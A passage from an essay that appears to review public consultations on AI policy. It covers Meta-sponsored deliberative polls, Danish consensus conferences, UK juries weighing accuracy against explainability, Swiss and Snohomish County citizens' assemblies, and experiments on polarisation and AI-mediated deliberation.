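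The Colorado sample is too small to detect most effects of deliberation. In the American part of the 2023 forum, a net change had to be about half a point to be significant. If opinions vary as much in Colorado, the threshold there would be slightly more than one point. Only one of the 144 net changes measured in 2023, the Brazilian result on past conversations, was that large. The national sample would have a threshold of about half a point, so it is much more informative about whether opinions changed.

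The legislature has since rewritten the law. The 2026 revision replaced a specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with a statement that existing discrimination laws apply, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The revision also dropped the requirement that companies using these systems complete lengthy impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027, according to a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. Anyone citing the deliberation in support of the law should check that participants discussed the provisions that survived.

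An earlier experiment, published in *AI & Society*, examined governments' use of AI to relocate refugees, assign people to welfare-to-work programmes, and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about the cases, according to the abstract in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The researchers surveyed a control group before and after, so this is stronger evidence than the British debate on GM crops, whose board concluded that people grow more sceptical as they learn. The two findings concern different technologies and don't contradict each other, but together they are a reason not to assume that information moves opinion in one direction.

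The design measures the effect of the whole event, so separating the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion requires a different kind of experiment.

### AI agents and conditions for using them

Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft jointly sponsored the Industry-Wide Forum in November 2025, working with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab to consult 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it.

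Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it instead of guessing from their location or language. Both accounts omit percentages, so they don't show how large the majorities were or how far discussion changed them.

These answers are useful to product designers because a condition like "Ask before paying" is specific enough to build. But it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable once a company has met it. Suppose an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong person, and users catch nine out of ten of these errors when asked to approve payments. One payment in 100,000 would still go to the wrong person. The published findings don't show whether participants would accept that error rate, or whether they would accept ten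 times as many errors in return for never having to approve anything.

The other forums have the same limitation. None of the 36 proposals with published ratings from 2023 includes a probability of harm. The proposals on smart glasses list people who might decide, and the published findings on Colorado and public services don't include a maximum error rate. The parole case would have been a natural place to ask for one. Organizers could have shown participants how many people an algorithm would wrongly keep in prison and how many of the people it released would reoffend, then asked which combination they would accept.

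Some questions in the wearables forum did describe a trade-off. Participants rated their willingness to share financial data in return for help with taxes and investments, and to share their preferences in return for recommendations, such as a holiday plan. Urban participants averaged 4.5 for financial data and 5.8 for preferences, and rural participants averaged 3.1 and 4.1, so both groups were more willing to share their preferences. But the questions didn't give the chance of a leak, so the ratings mix people's estimates of the danger with their tolerance for it, as most polls on AI do.

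Rating proposals separately also lets people avoid choosing between them. After the 2023 forum, 71 per cent of American participants supported using online activity to personalise a chatbot with the user's permission, and 65 per cent wanted chatbots to prioritise standard answers that don't rely on user data. At least 35 per cent must therefore have supported both. A developer could reconcile the two by making standard answers the default and personalisation a choice, but the participants didn't say they meant this.

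Like an ordinary survey, a deliberative poll could measure risk tolerance by randomly varying the stated error rate, but it would also let experts explain what "one in a million" means and participants ask about the downsides of a delay. It would need a much larger sample than the 393 Americans who took part in 2023.

Such a question would also need to cover the technical material that forums have found hardest to teach. After the wearables forum, 79 per cent of Americans could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, up from 51 per cent. Only 13 per cent knew what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before. People can decide how many leaked conversations they would tolerate without knowing that, but they might need more technical understanding to judge whether to believe an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

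### Company sponsorship and outside checks

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. The companies' influence is easier to see in the questions. In 2024, one guiding question was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. That wording assumes that they should. For the wearables forum, Meta asked how expectations of privacy change as the devices become more common, which assumes that the devices will spread.

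The answer options had the same gap. Participants in the wearables forum could say that individuals, companies, governments or the glasses' own AI should decide how people use the glasses, or that there should be no rules, but they could not choose to keep recording glasses out of public places altogether. Someone who wanted that could at best pick a decision-maker who might agree. No forum asked participants whether companies should build more capable AI at all, or what chance of disaster would be acceptable if they did.

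Outside reviewers checked the materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, they included academics from two Indian institutions, the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which had worked with Anthropic on its public constitution. Some also answered participants' questions. Their independence varied. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the organisation as a partner of the forum. Reviewers can correct a slanted argument or add a missing one, but even a balanced briefing on how to personalise an agent leaves out the case for not building it.

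The events may make people more favourable to AI. The wearables report compares ten national samples from three years of forums, and in every one the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives was higher after the event than before, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The report doesn't subtract the controls' changes from these figures. The materials may have been too positive about AI, or people may have come to like chatbots by trying them, since the share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points during the 2023 forum. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, uses the 2023 data to study whether optimism rises more in some groups than in others.

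The result on past conversations is harder to attribute to the sponsor's influence. Meta earns most of its money from advertising based on personal data, yet its forum turned participants against using such data in secret. Findings like this deserve more trust than ones that suit the companies, such as participants' openness to riskier agents once there are safeguards.

Participants' impressions were mostly good. In the wearables forum, 87 per cent of American participants found the event valuable and more than 90 per cent said the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But 20 per cent agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is a lot for software meant to be a neutral moderator. The lab could test for such influence by having human moderators lead a random half of the groups. It could test the sponsor's influence by letting the company's critics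 write the briefing for a random half and comparing the final ratings.

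## Consensus conferences, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, members of a consensus conference or a citizens' assembly write the proposals themselves. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, values deliberative polls but describes them as interactive surveys, and argues that drafting proposals together is much more complex and difficult. Joint drafting also keeps the group small, since a thousand people can't settle the wording of a paragraph. The AI panels discussed below had 18 to 40 members, so it matters a great deal whether another panel would have written the same proposals.

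### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament and encouraged debate about new technologies, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. It borrowed the idea from American medicine, where panels of doctors met to agree on the best treatment for a condition, and gave the seats to lay people. The usual procedure has six steps:

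1. The board picks a topical, disputed subject that depends on expert knowledge, and appoints a planning group with varied views to oversee the process.
2. It writes to a random sample of one or two thousand adults. (The early conferences used newspaper advertisements.) People who want to take part send a letter about themselves and their reasons, and the board picks about 14 who differ in age, sex, education, occupation and region.
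3. Over two preparatory weekends, the panel reads a briefing, writes the questions that the conference will address, and helps choose the experts who will answer them.
4. The conference itself is open to the public. On the first day, each expert answers the panel's questions in a short talk.
5. The panel cross-examines the experts, then withdraws to write its report, often late into the night.
6. On the last day, the panel reads the report aloud. Experts may correct factual errors but can't change the panel's opinions. The board then sends the report to members of parliament.

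Two weekends and a three- or four-day conference add up to seven or eight days, about twice the average Česnulaitytė found for consensus conferences in general.

The third step gives the panel a freedom that participants in the company-sponsored forums lacked. For example, a Danish panel on smart glasses could have asked about banning them from public places. The recruitment method is less convincing because requiring an application letter puts off people who dislike writing, and the board's staff choose the final panel instead of drawing lots.

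Aiming for consensus can also make recommendations vaguer. Fourteen people can easily agree that regulators should "take great care", because each can interpret it differently. A panel may record a minority view, but tired members who want to finish have a reason to settle for vaguer wording instead.

Evaluators have generally been more impressed by how the panels worked than by their influence. Guston (1999) studied the first US consensus conference, held near Boston in 1997 on telecommunications and democracy. The participants learned a good deal, but Guston found little sign of a direct effect on policy. *Publics at the Technology Table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared conferences on genetically modified food held in Denmark, Canada and Australia in March 1999. All three lay panels coped with the technical material and asked for clear labelling.

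### Whether different panels agree

The three 1999 panels heard different experts in different countries, so their agreement on labelling is fairly good evidence that a fourth panel would have asked for it too. But labelling is easy to agree on, since panellists give up nothing by asking for it and everyone can still eat what they like.

For the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, researchers led by Arizona State University recruited 74 people for six panels in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. They asked every panel how the United States should manage technologies that might enhance human abilities, such as brain implants for healthy people. Each panel met in person for a weekend. Members from all six sites then joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they typed messages to one another and to experts. Each panel met again for a final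 weekend and wrote its own report.

The organisers, Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), found that the panels' reports agreed on many points. Panels doubted that existing regulation was adequate, wanted the public to be better informed, worried about unequal access, and put treating disease ahead of enhancing healthy people.

These six matching reports are weaker evidence of repeatability than reports from independent panels would be. The panels read the same briefing and questioned the same experts, and their members talked to each other online for up to 18 hours before anyone wrote a final report, so an idea from the Wisconsin panel could easily have reached the Georgia panel. The shared recommendations are also too broad to show whether the panels would agree about a particular implant.

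Open-ended reports are also hard to compare because an omission can have several explanations. If five panels recommend something and the sixth doesn't mention it, the sixth may have rejected the idea, run out of time, or never thought of it. Giving separate panels the same fixed choices avoids this problem, as was done with two British juries on AI.

### The juries on explanation and accuracy

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The juries had to decide whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. Both heard the same presentations and had the same two facilitators, but no juror served on both. Three outsiders checked the materials for bias.

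The jurors compared three AI systems. An expert system provided a full explanation of its reasoning but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest was as accurate as the human expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. A deep learning system was more accurate than the human expert but provided no explanation. The jurors discussed the systems' advantages and disadvantages in four scenarios, then voted anonymously and listed up to three reasons.

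| Scenario | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | Most accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In both medical scenarios, at least 31 of the 36 jurors chose accuracy over an explanation. About three-quarters accepted lower accuracy in the other two scenarios to get at least a partial explanation.

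Jurors put accuracy first in the medical cases because an accurate stroke diagnosis saves lives, and doctors rarely explain how they reached one anyway. A patient who gets a kidney mainly wants to know that it is a good match. Accuracy seemed less valuable in recruitment because there may be no single best person for the job. Jurors also thought that rejected applicants and offenders could use an explanation to do better in future. They suspected that data about both groups were more subjective or biased than medical data, and wanted people to be able to spot the bias. But some argued that a system without explanations might still be fairer than a prejudiced police officer.

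The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. In Manchester, the systems offering full, partial and no explanation tied with six votes each. In Coventry, 14 jurors chose the partial explanation, three chose no explanation and one chose the full explanation. A regulator would therefore have received a clear recommendation on recruitment from the Coventry jury alone but none from the Manchester jury alone.

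If both juries had come from a population with the same views, and jurors had voted independently, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With four scenarios to compare, the chance of at least one such gap would be about 7 per cent. Jurors don't vote independently after five days together, though, so large gaps between juries are probably more common than that. The juries were much closer on whether applicants should get any explanation at all, with 12 of 18 jurors in Manchester and 15 of 18 in Coventry preferring a system that gave one.

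Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses could also explain the difference between medicine and the other uses. The witnesses on medicine included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes, while those on recruitment and criminal justice were professionals who might use the systems. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a victim of crime might have changed some votes. The organisers recruited most jurors through a job website, offering £500 for the week, rather than through a random mailing. The juries still resembled the English population on most traits and on prior attitudes to automation.

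A much larger set of surveys gives partial support. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,344 Americans to place a slider between a completely accurate AI that explains nothing and a completely explainable one that is never accurate, for decisions ranging from allocating vaccines to hiring. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. In a separate survey that didn't present the two as a trade-off, people rated explanation as more than moderately important however accurate the system was. An organiser who doesn't tell participants that explanation can reduce accuracy will therefore find that they want it almost everywhere.

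The surveys and the juries gave different results on how high stakes affect the importance of explanation. Jurors cared most about explanation in the scenario on predicting reoffending, where the stakes are high. Their reasons suggest that data quality and the usefulness of an explanation mattered as well as the stakes. The slider survey did not cover criminal justice, so it can't resolve the difference.

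Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should differ by field. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, helped to fund the juries and later drew on the findings in its guidance.

### Assemblies in Switzerland and Washington State

Two recent assemblies gave their members more freedom. The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and the University of Geneva held one for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Snohomish County, near Seattle, held the other in May and June 2026 to advise the county council on the local government's own use of AI. In size and length, both are closer to citizens' juries than to the 19-day assemblies in Česnulaitytė's data.

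| | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 7,000 | 15,000, plus about 250 delivered by hand |
| Members chosen | 40 | 40 |
| Members who took part to the end | 40 | 29 |
| Time | Four days over two weekends | About 40 hours over three weekends |
| Voting | Votes to settle disagreements, with no stated threshold | Anonymous, with 80 per cent needed to pass |
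| Result | 19 numbered proposals | 35 recommendations |

The Swiss figures come from EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), which announces 20 proposals but numbers only 19 in its English version. Of the 7,000 people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to take part for four days. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. A weighted lottery fully corrected the difference in education but only partly corrected the political difference.

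On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard more expert presentations, including another by the same professor. Members then chose five issues, divided into five groups to set objectives, and drafted proposals that the whole assembly edited on a large screen.

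One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL, the organiser, as an example recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and questionnaire respondents already trusted universities more than any other institution. Members might have proposed the funding anyway, but the result would be easier to believe if the organiser had no research budget of its own.

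The proposals also leave out some concerns people had beforehand. In the questionnaire, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 90 per cent wanted AI systems to always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The preamble includes a call for limits on AI's autonomy, but none of the proposals sets such a limit or requires a chatbot to identify itself. The assembly instead proposed a label for human work.

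The Snohomish assembly began after journalists reported that officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, ran it. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members heard from AI experts, lawyers and a former prime minister of Norway. They also acted out scenes, such as someone reporting a heart attack to an automated phone line that could not interpret the call. Each member received $500.

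Accounts differ on how many people took part. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, the number selected. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly, reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the end. Losing 11 of 40 members matters because people do not drop out at random. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout among young people, racial minorities, and people with less education or less permanent housing. It proposes using past dropout rates to choose substitutes in advance.

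Some members resented the assembly's narrow remit. Jessica Rhodes wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but facilitators kept returning the discussion to the county's own use of AI. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually accepted them as an appendix. Californians and Canadians had raised the same subject unprompted in their open consultations, so the assembly's agenda nearly excluded a concern that open formats easily bring out.

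Members also never heard from the county staff who use the systems, because the county executive kept those staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That made undue influence less likely, but it meant members had to write rules for people they couldn't question.

### Principles, rules and limits

The two sets of recommendations differ most in how precisely they state what someone should do. A recommendation is an enforceable rule if an outsider could tell when someone has broken it. It is an explicit risk limit if it sets a number beyond which a system must stop or change. The rest are general principles, or programmes such as funding, education and new public bodies.

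| Recommendation, shortened | Assembly | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Create a federal office for AI | Swiss | Principle or programme |
| Spend more on sport, theatre and other social activities | Swiss | Principle or programme |
| Let authors refuse the use of their work by AI | Swiss | Enforceable rule |
| Tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses | Swiss | Enforceable rule |
| Use AI only where it is the best solution | Snohomish | Principle or programme |
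| Tell residents at once, in plain words or with an obvious banner, that they are dealing with AI | Snohomish | Enforceable rule |
| Have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Snohomish | Enforceable rule |
| Audit each system as often as its risk class requires | Snohomish | Enforceable rule |

Only three of the 19 Swiss proposals count as enforceable rules, even on a generous count. One is a tax and another is a law with an independent body to audit good practice, and both would need definitions before anyone could enforce them. The other 16 are principles or programmes, and none is a risk limit.

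News coverage of Snohomish describes ten of the 35 recommendations. Seven are enforceable rules, three are principles or programmes, and none is a risk limit. Besides the rules in the table, participants recommended that the county disclose when it uses AI to answer emails, leave final decisions to humans, give residents legal recourse if their data is leaked, and publish a data safety plan (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*; KNKX). Journalists probably picked the more concrete recommendations, so the share of rules among all 35 may be lower.

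The difference probably has more to do with the remit than with the people. The Swiss members had four days to consider AI in society as a whole. The Snohomish members had six days to advise one county, which had given them a list of the AI tools it was using. This narrower remit frustrated Rhodes, but it also made rules easier to write.

At the Snohomish assembly, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent, and others thought 5 per cent more appropriate. KNKX doesn't report whether either figure passed. No organiser seems to have asked for a number, so this suggests that lay people will propose limits when they are thinking about actual systems.

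A single error rate is a poor limit, though, unless it also specifies how serious the errors are and how much the tool helps. A translation tool that garbles one sentence in ten may still help someone who would otherwise understand nothing. The county also uses a tool that suggests what emergency operators should ask callers, and a bad suggestion in one call out of ten could lead to deaths. The assembly partly addressed this by recommending that the frequency of audits depend on a system's risk class. One member wanted a new oversight board of experts, residents and county staff to assign the classes, which would give the board much of the decision about acceptable risk.

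### What a small panel can establish

Critics of small panels object that 29 or 40 people can't show what a population thinks. For a yes-or-no vote, a random sample of 29 has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. One person's vote can also decide a result. In Snohomish, a recommendation that AI should assist employees and not replace whole departments received 79 per cent and failed. With 29 voters, that is 23 votes, and one more would have passed it.

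The high threshold makes the recommendations that pass more trustworthy. Suppose panels of 29 come from a population that has heard the same evidence, and members vote independently.

| Support in the informed population | Chance that a panel of 29 passes the proposal |
|---|---|
| 60% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 94% |

A recommendation that passes therefore almost certainly has majority support among informed people like the panel's members. One that fails may be nearly as popular, so the council should treat the proposals that fell short of 80 per cent as undecided. The assembly's report lists those with more than half the votes as having "broad support". The calculation overstates the certainty of majority support if a persuasive speaker sways the whole room. Jillian Youngblood of Civic Genius was reassured that different groups within the assembly came up with similar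 ideas, but those groups had heard the same experts and exchanged members.

Defenders of small panels reply that a panel is useful for the reasons it gives and the conditions it attaches, rather than for its percentages. They are right about finding reasons, because if one person in ten would raise a certain consideration, a panel of 29 will include at least one such person about 95 per cent of the time. A panel that small can still miss rare harms, so finding those calls for an open consultation.

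A regulator can also apply a panel's reasons to cases the panel never discussed. The British juries did not consider loans, but a refused borrower resembles a rejected job applicant, who can use an explanation to do better next time. By the jurors' reasoning, a lender should explain its decisions even if that makes them somewhat less accurate. A regulator could not have inferred this from a vote of 20 out of 36 on recruitment alone.

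The reply fails when both sides have good reasons and someone has to decide how to weigh them. Everyone in Manchester understood the case for accuracy and the case for explanation, and the vote still split three ways. The same would probably happen with a catastrophe limit, because a panel could list every reason for and against accepting a 1-in-10,000 risk without agreeing on the number. Researchers can then use a larger sample to measure how people weigh the reasons a small panel has found. For the explanation question, they could describe the same decision to a few thousand people and vary at random whether the person affected can do anything with the explanation.

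## Experiments on what makes participants change their minds

Members of an assembly or a deliberative poll read a briefing, question experts, talk to strangers and answer a questionnaire, often for the second time. Any of these could change an opinion. For example, a participant might be happy on Friday for a chatbot to use old conversations without saying so, but oppose it by Sunday. They may have learned that this could endanger someone who shares a computer with a violent partner (information). Another participant may have convinced them that the convenience isn't worth it (discussion). They may have noticed that everyone else at the table objected (social pressure). Or the first questionnaire may have made them think about the issue, so that they would have changed their mind even if they had stayed at home (repeated questioning).

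A decision-maker should care whether participants changed their minds because they learned a fact or because they wanted to fit in. Other people who learn the same fact may well change their minds in the same way, so an opinion based on it is a fair guide to what an informed public would want. Someone who changed their mind to fit in might have moved the other way in a different group.

Researchers can account for the effect of repeated questioning by giving the same surveys to a control group, as Meta's 2023 forum did. To separate the other causes of opinion change, they have to give different participants different parts of the event.

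### Two local issues in New Haven

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment within a weekend deliberative poll held near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants discussed whether the regional airport should expand and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Eight small groups, chosen at random, discussed tax sharing on Saturday morning and the airport that afternoon, while the other eight discussed them in the reverse order. Everyone returned to both issues on Sunday.

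Participants answered the same questions in a first interview, after the Saturday morning session, and at the end. By the second questionnaire, both halves of the group had received the same briefing and had the same chance to talk to friends and family. They differed only in which issue they had discussed that morning.

| Support for voluntary or state-encouraged tax sharing over local control (−1 to 1) | First interview | After the morning session | End of the weekend |
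|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed tax sharing in the morning (68 people) | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport in the morning (64 people) | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

The morning session raised support for sharing by 0.31, slightly more than if every person had moved one step on a five-step scale, for instance from neutral to "agree somewhat". Support barely changed among the half who had only the briefing, the conversations at home and the repeated questions, but it rose by 0.32 once they discussed the issue too.

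People who had discussed the airport moved by 0.17 on that issue and the others by 0.09, a difference that chance could easily produce. Farrar and colleagues suggest the difference was small because the airport was already familiar. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. Two issues are too few to establish this explanation, but a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, also reports larger changes on less prominent issues in other deliberative polls (*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*).

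If the pattern holds for AI, a weekend of deliberation could change many people's minds about the acceptable chance of a catastrophe, because most people have rarely discussed it. That is a good reason both to let them deliberate before anyone relies on their answers and to worry about who writes the briefing.

The New Haven design doesn't separate the effects of discussion and information, because each session combined small-group talk with questions to a panel of experts. The half that discussed tax sharing in the morning also learned far more about it, with their share of correct answers to factual questions rising from 24 to 64 per cent, compared with 27 to 34 per cent in the other half. A lecture by the same experts might have had a similar effect, as might an hour of serious private thought, which few experiments have tested. Researchers usually compare participants with people who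 received nothing, or who received the reading without being encouraged to think it through.

### Disagreeing about the same thing

Farrar and colleagues also tested whether deliberation makes majority votes more meaningful. When a panel chooses among three or more options, each one can lose a majority vote to another. The options might be using old conversations without notice, giving one notice at registration, or giving notice every time.

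| Share of the panel | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Silent use | One notice | Notice every time |
| One third | One notice | Notice every time | Silent use |
| One third | Notice every time | Silent use | One notice |

Two-thirds of this panel prefer silent use to one notice, two-thirds prefer one notice to a notice every time, and two-thirds prefer a notice every time to silent use. The winner depends on the order of the votes, so a company could get whichever answer it wanted by choosing the order.

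This can't happen if the options form a line, here from least to most notice, and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. The last third of the panel breaks the pattern by preferring both extremes to the middle. Farrar and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one line:

S = m ÷ n

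S is the share of participants in the largest subgroup with single-peaked preferences. On tax sharing, S rose from 0.47 to 0.78 in the half that had discussed the issue by midday, and from 0.56 to 0.63 in the half that had not. People still disagreed about how much revenue to share, but more of them saw the options as points on a scale from less to more sharing. A developer choosing among several possible rules would benefit from the same effect.

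### Why groups in Colorado became more extreme

Discussion can also push people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 people from two cities in Colorado, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People from each city met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, and the gap between the cities widened. Researchers use the term "group polarisation" for a group's movement towards a more extreme version of its starting view.

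Even people's anonymous answers became more extreme, so they weren't just going along with the group in public. But social pressure can also change what people privately believe. A group of liberals also hears mostly liberal arguments, so each member hears new reasons for a view they already hold and few against it. The experiment can't separate the effect of these one-sided arguments from the effect of wanting to fit in.

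Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the same effect in 21 deliberative polls. They had 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue, and they put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure of polarisation is:

P = (group's average after − group's average before) × side

Each group's change is multiplied by +1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and by −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore scores 0.1, and so does one that moves from 0.4 to 0.3. The measure of influence is similar and is based on whether each group moved towards the initial views of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members.

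| Possible distortion | Average size | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views became more alike | 0.013 | 60% |
| The group moved towards the nearer extreme | −0.022 | 45% |
| The group moved towards the men's starting view | 0.008 | 46% |
| The group moved towards the better-educated members' starting view | −0.013 | 45% |
| The group moved towards the richer members' starting view | 0.000 | 49% |

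On average the groups moved slightly towards the middle, but individual participants did change their minds, by an average of 0.2, or most of one step on a five-step scale. Regression to the mean could explain some of the movement towards the middle, but probably not enough to hide polarisation as consistent as Colorado's. James Fishkin, a co-author of the paper, invented the deliberative poll and has an interest in the result. But Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, reached a similar conclusion from their own large randomised experiment.

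An average near zero is less reassuring to an organiser who has only one group, because the group polarised in 45 per cent of cases and nobody can tell in advance whether a particular panel will.

### Design differences behind the clash

The two sides disagree less than their results suggest. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributed this to the setting, where organisers present materials with competing claims on each issue. Schkade and colleagues expected their own result to recur unless organisers introduced safeguards.

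The most obvious difference is that the Colorado researchers grouped people with their neighbours in cities dominated by one political side, while deliberative polls assign a random sample to tables at random, so most tables contain both sides. Deliberative polls also provide a balanced briefing and experts who disagree. Luskin and colleagues add that their participants never have to agree on anything. Moderators discourage shows of hands, and people give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire.

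In a 2019 national deliberative poll that brought Republicans and Democrats together, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Fishkin's explanation is that many of these Republicans had worried about tax and crime, then learned that such immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. But they had also spent a weekend with Democrats, and the before-and-after figures can't show whether that or the information mattered more.

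Comparing Colorado with the deliberative polls can't show which safeguard matters, because the designs differ in several ways. Theory is little help either, since Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, found no integrated account of what obstructs deliberation.

This uncertainty matters most for citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences. They can copy the mixed tables and balanced experts of deliberative polls, but they can't avoid a joint decision, because their purpose is to produce a joint report. The good record of deliberative polls may therefore not apply to them. An assembly could at least ask members for a confidential answer before and after each discussion to check whether its groups are polarising.

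### Education, expertise and moderators

The near-zero averages for gender, education and income are the best evidence that well-off men don't simply get their way in deliberative polls. Better-educated participants moved 0.057 towards the rest of their group, while less-educated participants moved 0.023 towards the better-educated. Random error could make both subgroups seem to converge, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. Luskin and colleagues also cite a study by Alice Siu, now at the Stanford lab, in which advantaged and disadvantaged members spoke for about the same length of time.

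None of this covers technical expertise, the kind of status most likely to matter on an AI panel. A member who writes software for a living may strongly influence the group's view of whether a chatbot can safely remember people, whatever that member's sex or income. Organisers could test for this influence with the same formula by recording each member's occupation and checking whether groups move towards the technical members' starting views.

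Moderators may also influence participants' opinions. The software that replaces them on the Stanford lab's platform can suggest neglected arguments to quiet members. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly consistent results.

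So a moderator's personality probably isn't what changes minds in these events. But the software also keeps order, so the trials don't show what would happen without any moderation. Gelauff and colleagues helped build the platform, and both trials are still under review.

### Whether the changes last

Researchers know much less about what happens after participants go home. In New Haven, the people who discussed tax sharing on Saturday morning had not returned to their earlier opinions by Sunday, but that was only a day later. About a year after the 2019 national poll of more than 500 people, a follow-up survey found that participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, but participants could have stayed more engaged and still returned to their old opinions on particular policies.

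Even if a change in participants' views fades, the views they gave at the end of the consultation may have been a good estimate of informed opinion, because people forget facts and go back to hearing one side. But those views are a weaker basis for a lasting rule. If most participants once again accept a company using their conversations without telling them a year later, a company that forbade the practice can say its rule reflects what people thought when they were informed, but not what its users want now. Organisers could cheaply check whether changes last by sending participants and controls the same questionnaire after six or twelve months.

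### A machine that drafts the common ground

AI systems can now do some of the mediating themselves. In experiments published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system of language models named after a philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
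2. One model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner, so the machine in effect holds a simulated election.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it in the same way.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups ended up less divided than they began. The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority views by how many participants held them, but its revisions after the critiques gave minority views more weight than that.

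Members exchanged views only through the written statements, so they can't have converged because someone spoke confidently or at length. Social pressure could still have influenced them, because members could infer where the others stood from a text presented as the group's opinion. Many members can also endorse a statement because it is vague, as can happen with a panel's joint report.

### People who would rather not talk to a machine

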